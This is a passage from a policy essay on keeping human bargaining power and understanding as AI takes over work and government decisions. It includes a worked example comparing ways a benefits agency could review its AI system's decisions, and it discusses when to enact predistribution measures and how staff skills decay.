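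Competition affects all of these measures. A commercial firm would struggle to sustain the extra 20% if its rivals skipped the practice, unless regulators required it of everyone. A public benefits office has no rivals and could start immediately if its budget allowed.

### Readable institutions and private people

One possible compromise is to make institutions understandable to people while protecting people's privacy from those institutions. Meta's programme did nearly the opposite, recording employees in detail while the company has not explained how it used the data.

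The settlement suits much of what a government does. A benefits office can publish its rules, software versions, contracts and error rates without identifying any claimant. It can show each claimant her own file and the names of the officials who opened it, and let a judge see the file if she appeals. Officials would see only the information they needed to decide her claim, and the office would share none of it with other departments.

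Protecting both privacy and understanding is harder when a decision about one person depends on information about another. A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the employer treated her fairly unless she knows something about the person who got the job. An independent auditor could compare the two applications and report only whether the employer had followed its own criteria. Drago and Laine imagine AI auditors that could run an agreed check like this on confidential records. This would preserve privacy, but the applicant would understand less about the decision and would have to trust the auditor instead of judging for herself.

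The settlement also assumes that people and institutions are easy to tell apart. But someone who owns thousands of AI agents might control more housing or credit than a government department does and still legally be a private individual. If the law protected all of that person's affairs as personal, it would hide power that the settlement should expose. The duty to be readable should therefore depend on how much power someone has over others, whatever their legal form.

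The conflict is most serious when an institution's workers hold its knowledge. The tobacco monopoly could not have published how it repaired its machines without revealing the maintenance workers' secrets and so taking away most of their power. Managers who try to regain control may also damage the work. Cynthia Colmellere studied a workshop where managers used the repair of a machine to reorganise the shop and restore their authority, which jeopardised the repair.

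It helps to separate the reasons for a decision from the skill behind it. A medical assessor who refuses a benefit has power over the claimant, so she should state which rule and which evidence persuaded her, but she doesn't have to let her employer record every click she makes while reading the file. A mechanic doesn't owe the public reasons in the same way, but other people's safety may depend on the repair, so someone else has to be able to carry it out. A professional body or union could keep the repair manual, open it to inspectors and anyone who has to make the repair, and require the employer to negotiate before using the manual to train AI.

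Sometimes an assessor can't explain her reasons without revealing her skill. She may doubt a medical report because of small inconsistencies that she has learned to notice over 20 years, and she can justify a refusal only by describing them. Claimants' right to reasons should prevail here, because they could lose the income they live on. But after a few hundred such explanations, the office will have a good description of the assessor's judgement and may need her less. She and her colleagues should therefore negotiate a royalty or another lasting claim before they start writing the explanations, while the office still depends on what they know.

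## Choosing and ordering the measures: a worked case

A benefits agency never has enough expert judgement to apply fully to every case, so it has to decide where to use it. In this invented example, an agency's AI system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, and 40,000 (4%) of them are wrong. The agency has 100 caseworkers, who each have 1,500 hours a year to check decisions.

If staff have to sign every decision, they have nine minutes for each. Suppose they catch 10% of the errors, or 4,000. If they study only the 200,000 riskiest cases, they have 45 minutes for each. Suppose these cases contain half the errors and staff catch 60% of those, or 12,000.

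The second plan catches three times as many errors but gives the staff less power. If every decision needs their signature, they can stop all of them by refusing to sign. If they study only the riskiest fifth, refusing stops only those decisions, and the other 800,000 go ahead.

The United States already does something like the second plan for federal disability benefits. State offices make the first decision, and the Social Security Administration must by law review at least half of all approvals before they take effect. It uses a statistical model to choose those most likely to be wrong. According to its *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, federal staff reviewed 358,000 approvals in the 2024 fiscal year and returned about 14,700 for correction, which led to about 5,700 reversals. The reviews cost $74 million, including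 appeals, and should save an estimated $919 million.

This legal requirement covers only decisions in the claimant's favour. Because correcting a wrongful approval saves the government money and correcting a wrongful refusal costs it money, managers could tune the risk score to find only wrongful approvals. The agency in this example should therefore reserve a fixed share of its deep reviews for refusals and cuts.

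### A third plan

The agency could combine deep review with a veto that covers every decision. Suppose it releases decisions in 50 weekly batches of 20,000, and no batch takes effect until a panel of five caseworkers consents. Each week the panel studies 100 decisions drawn at random from those that nobody else has checked. At 45 minutes per decision, this takes 75 hours, and the members spend another five hours each discussing the results. Over a year the panel uses 5,000 of the agency's 150,000 hours.

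The remaining hours are enough for about 193,000 deep reviews, which catch about 11,600 errors. The panel's random files add about 75.

| Plan | Cases studied | Errors caught | Decisions a staff refusal can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 1,000,000, for 9 minutes each | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Study the riskiest cases | 200,000, for 45 minutes each | 12,000 | 200,000 |
| Deep review and panel consent | About 198,000, for 45 minutes each | About 11,700 | 1,000,000 |

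The panel may also prevent enough errors to offset the 300 or so it adds. Normally 2.5% of the unchecked decisions are wrong, so the panel should find one or two errors in its 100 files. It could hold any batch in which it finds five or more. It would then hold about one sound batch a year by chance. If a faulty software update raised the error rate to 10%, the panel would have a 72% chance of holding the first bad batch and a 92% chance of holding at least one of the first two. Each bad batch would contain about 1,200 more errors than usual, all in cases that no one would open under the second plan.

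Holding a batch also costs money, which claimants shouldn't have to pay. Existing payments should therefore continue, and people the system has approved should receive provisional payments. If a batch contains 2,000 cuts averaging £80 a week, each week's delay costs the agency £160,000, most of which goes to people whose cuts were correct.

The panel could fail in several ways:

- **Managers choose compliant members.** The agency can prevent this by drawing members by lot for three months at a time.
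- **The panel approves everything.** A large backlog makes refusal feel irresponsible, so auditors should slip an occasional faulty batch into the queue.
- **Staff use the veto in a pay dispute.** On the leverage account this is partly what it is for, but the public may turn against the panel. Provisional payments limit the harm to claimants.
- **The agency keeps the panel and dismisses everyone else.** Five people could still approve every batch, but the agency would catch a few hundred errors a year instead of 11,700. The law therefore has to set a minimum number of deep reviews as well as requiring consent.

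Even if the panel works, over 28,000 wrong decisions still go out each year, so claimants need a right of appeal under all three plans.

### When the ranking changes

The case for deep review depends mostly on how few errors staff can catch in nine minutes. If they caught 30% in that time, signing everything would catch 12,000 errors, as many as deep review. At 35% it would catch 14,000 and also let staff stop every decision, so the agency would have no conflict to resolve. That could happen if most errors were obvious, such as a wrong date of birth on the first page. The agency can measure the rate by planting errors in a trial before it chooses a plan.

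The second plan can catch more errors than the first even without an accurate risk score. A fifth of the cases chosen at random would contain 8,000 errors, and staff would catch 4,800 of them, still more than by signing everything. The second plan does worse than the first only if the score is worse than random, which could happen if the AI system rated its own cases and was most confident where it was wrong.

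### What a country must win early

A national government has more measures to choose from than the agency, and some will get harder to enact the longer it waits. Huang and Manning (2025), in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, argue that by the time mass unemployment makes redistribution necessary, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid taxes and citizens too weak to demand their share. They therefore favour "predistribution", giving people capital, skills and access to AI before the inequality develops.

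A basic income could serve either purpose, depending on when it starts. If it starts early, a clerk can use it to train or buy shares while her employer still needs her. If it starts after AI has replaced her, she will need it for rent, and she will have little influence over whether the government keeps paying it.

One of their examples is the GI Bill, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Congress passed it in June 1944, while the government still needed soldiers to win the war. Another is Norway, which claimed the oil under its part of the North Sea in 1963, before anyone had found a large field there. It created its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. Both governments still needed their citizens, but Norway's experience suggests a useful order, in which a country secures the public's claim first and works out the details later.

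The measures that most need early action are a public share of capital income, binding human consent to decisions such as benefit cuts, and a minimum payment that people can enforce in court. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine would add a ban on AI systems owning assets or serving as company directors. They admit this sounds silly today, but want the principle in law before companies try to hand these roles to AI. A ban is also least disruptive while few companies depend on such arrangements.

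Delay may also make inequality harder to reverse. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) started the same wealth tax at progressively later dates in a simulated economy. The later the tax started, the more unequal the economy ended up, and each further delay added more inequality than the one before. The result illustrates a mechanism but doesn't provide a timetable, and some of the figures in that part of the study come from earlier versions of the model.

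Governments also have to allow for the time it takes to set up a policy. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) estimates that new public payments take one to three years, and retraining and other changes to the labour market take three to ten. In its simulations, labour's share of income fell by over 40% when rapid AI adoption was combined with small payments and a delay of more than two years. With larger payments and a delay of six months, labour's share stayed above 40% of income. Because the payments differed as well as the delay, these simulations don't show how much harm the delay alone did.

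A legislature can shorten the delay by passing a law now that takes effect automatically later. For example, monthly payments could begin once labour's share of national income had stayed five percentage points below its 2026 level for a year. Voters would use their influence while they had it, and the state would pay nothing unless the share fell that far for that long. A later government could repeal the law or change how it measured the share, so the law should name the statistic and let citizens sue if payments don't start.

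### What decays while a government waits

Some protections become less useful with delay because they depend on skills that people lose. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how this could happen in government. Politicians and the media concentrate on visible crises, so agencies move money and experts away from long-term work. They hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow, and their staff lose the ability to contest what the AI recommends. Sahoo models the loss like this:

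next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if staff don't use their skills)

An agency that delegates everything and lets its staff stop practising loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year and has about 16% left after ten years. One that delegates half its decisions and keeps its staff practising loses 4% a year and has 66% left after the same period.

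In Sahoo's main scenario, recovery becomes infeasible after 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Ordinary safeguards, such as formal ways to challenge decisions, postpone this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. Budgets that politicians can't divert during a crisis postpone it further, to about 38 years.

These dates deserve little confidence. Sahoo assumes there is a point of no return and takes the rates of decay partly from studies of memory and outsourcing. The supporting evidence from the US budget also mistakenly equates $150 billion of prevention spending in 2007 with about 86% of the federal budget, which was then about $2.7 trillion. The claim that people lose skills they don't use is much more plausible than any particular deadline.

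The invented agency should start deep reviews now. Suppose it delegated everything for ten years first, and the share of errors its staff could catch fell in proportion to their capacity. At Sahoo's main rates, that share would drop from 60% to about 9%, and deep review would catch fewer than 1,900 errors instead of 12,000. Even at the slowest rates, it would catch only about 7,200.

The first steps are inexpensive. The agency can test its reviewers, have experienced staff train their successors, and keep old versions of the AI system that auditors can still run. If a supplier deletes a version that made decisions in 2026, a later law can't restore it.

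### The risk of fixing the wrong rule

A country that acts early may entrench a mistake. Two of the economic models imply different tax bases. Growiec and colleagues expect almost all income eventually to go to the owners of chips and robots. Wossnig assumes that competition drives down the return on robots, while the owners of AI models keep charging licence fees well above their costs. A constitution that named robots as the tax base would be right for the economy Growiec and colleagues expect, but nearly useless in Wossnig's.

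The best tax also depends on where the owners live. Wossnig finds that a wealth tax can work in a country whose residents own the AI, but not in one that imports it, because the valuable asset is abroad. An importing country does better by taxing AI revenue earned within its borders or licence fees sent abroad. A government that copied another country's tax could therefore miss most of the money. In Wossnig's simulation, foreign owners who reinvest all their profits in an importing country eventually own about 70% of its capital if it doesn't tax them effectively. If they take all their profits home as goods, they own none of its capital, but the country's output falls by about a quarter or more.

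Moral mistakes can last too. Sahoo fears that governments will build the values of 2026 into AI systems that still allocate resources in 2050, when people may care about different things. But the protected budgets Sahoo recommends carry some of the same risk, because only a supermajority could change them. Laws passed in an emergency can be even worse. Drago and Laine cite the historical argument that powers governments gain in a crisis tend to outlast it, which is a reason to write the rules for AI before a disaster.

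A legislature can compare the two risks with a rough calculation. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of passing this year and, if it passes, a 30% chance of being badly designed. In five years, experts will know more, so the chance of a bad design will fall to 10%, but people will have lost leverage and the law will have only a 20% chance of passing.

| | Chance of a good law | Chance of a bad law |
|---|---|---|
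| Try now | 42% | 18% |
| Wait five years | 18% | 2% |

On these invented figures, trying now is better unless a bad law does more than one and a half times as much harm as a good law does good. Legislators can reduce that harm by entrenching only the public's claim, such as a fixed share of all capital income, and leaving the choice of taxes to ordinary laws with review dates. The claim shouldn't come up for renewal on those dates, because its opponents might by then be strong enough to end it.

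This gives a country the following order:

| When | What to do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| This year | Test reviewers, keep skilled staff practising, save records and old AI versions | Nobody can fully recreate them later |
| Before the next election | Pass the public's claim to capital income, binding consent to benefit cuts, an enforceable minimum payment and automatic triggers | People can still make refusal costly |
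| Start now, finish over ten years | Retrain workers and build staff capacity in courts and agencies | These take longest to set up |
| Later, with regular reviews | Choose the tax base, the size of any dividend above the minimum and detailed standards for explaining AI models | Knowledge is improving, and ordinary laws can change |

### If the two accounts are uncertain

Someone who fully accepts the comprehension account should choose the agency's second plan, because it catches the most errors. Someone who fully accepts the leverage account should prefer the first plan to the second, and choose the third if the panel's consent is real.

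For anyone in between, the agency can score each plan as a percentage of the best result on each account:

| Plan | Errors caught | Power to stop decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 33% | 100% |
| Study the riskiest cases | 100% | 20% |
| Deep review and panel consent | 97% | 100% |

If managers had only the first two plans to choose from, they should study the riskiest cases when they think the comprehension account is more than about 55% likely to be right. With the third plan available, they would need to be about 97% sure of that account to leave out the panel. Even if the panel had only a one-in-ten chance of keeping real power, they would need to be about 75% sure. These thresholds don't account for the harm from delays, and they assume that losing all power to stop decisions is as bad as catching no errors, which some managers will reject. But adding the panel sacrifices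 so little that the choice doesn't depend much on the exact weights.

A country's choice is less clear-cut, because a parliament has time for only a few difficult laws. If the comprehension account is right, parliament should begin with access to AI systems' reasoning, better explanations and training for reviewers, and ownership can wait. If the leverage account is right, it should begin with the public's claim to capital income and binding consent, because explanations would mostly cover decisions people couldn't change.

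If it is unsure, it should consider which mistake it could correct later. If it secures people's bargaining power first and then discovers that their main problem was a lack of understanding, they will have lost some skills but can still insist on explanations and training. If it improves understanding first and then discovers that the main problem was a lack of bargaining power, people will know what they have lost but have little left to bargain with. This favours securing bargaining power first. The main argument against doing so is that people who don't understand AI may give up their bargaining power for too little or fail to notice it shrinking.

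The most urgent measures on the two lists need mostly different resources. An agency can test its reviewers and save old AI versions with a few thousand hours of staff time and no new law, while a public claim to capital income needs a majority in parliament. An undecided government can therefore begin the tests at once and put its political effort into the claim. It can then use the test results to decide whether binding consent or better training for reviewers should come next.
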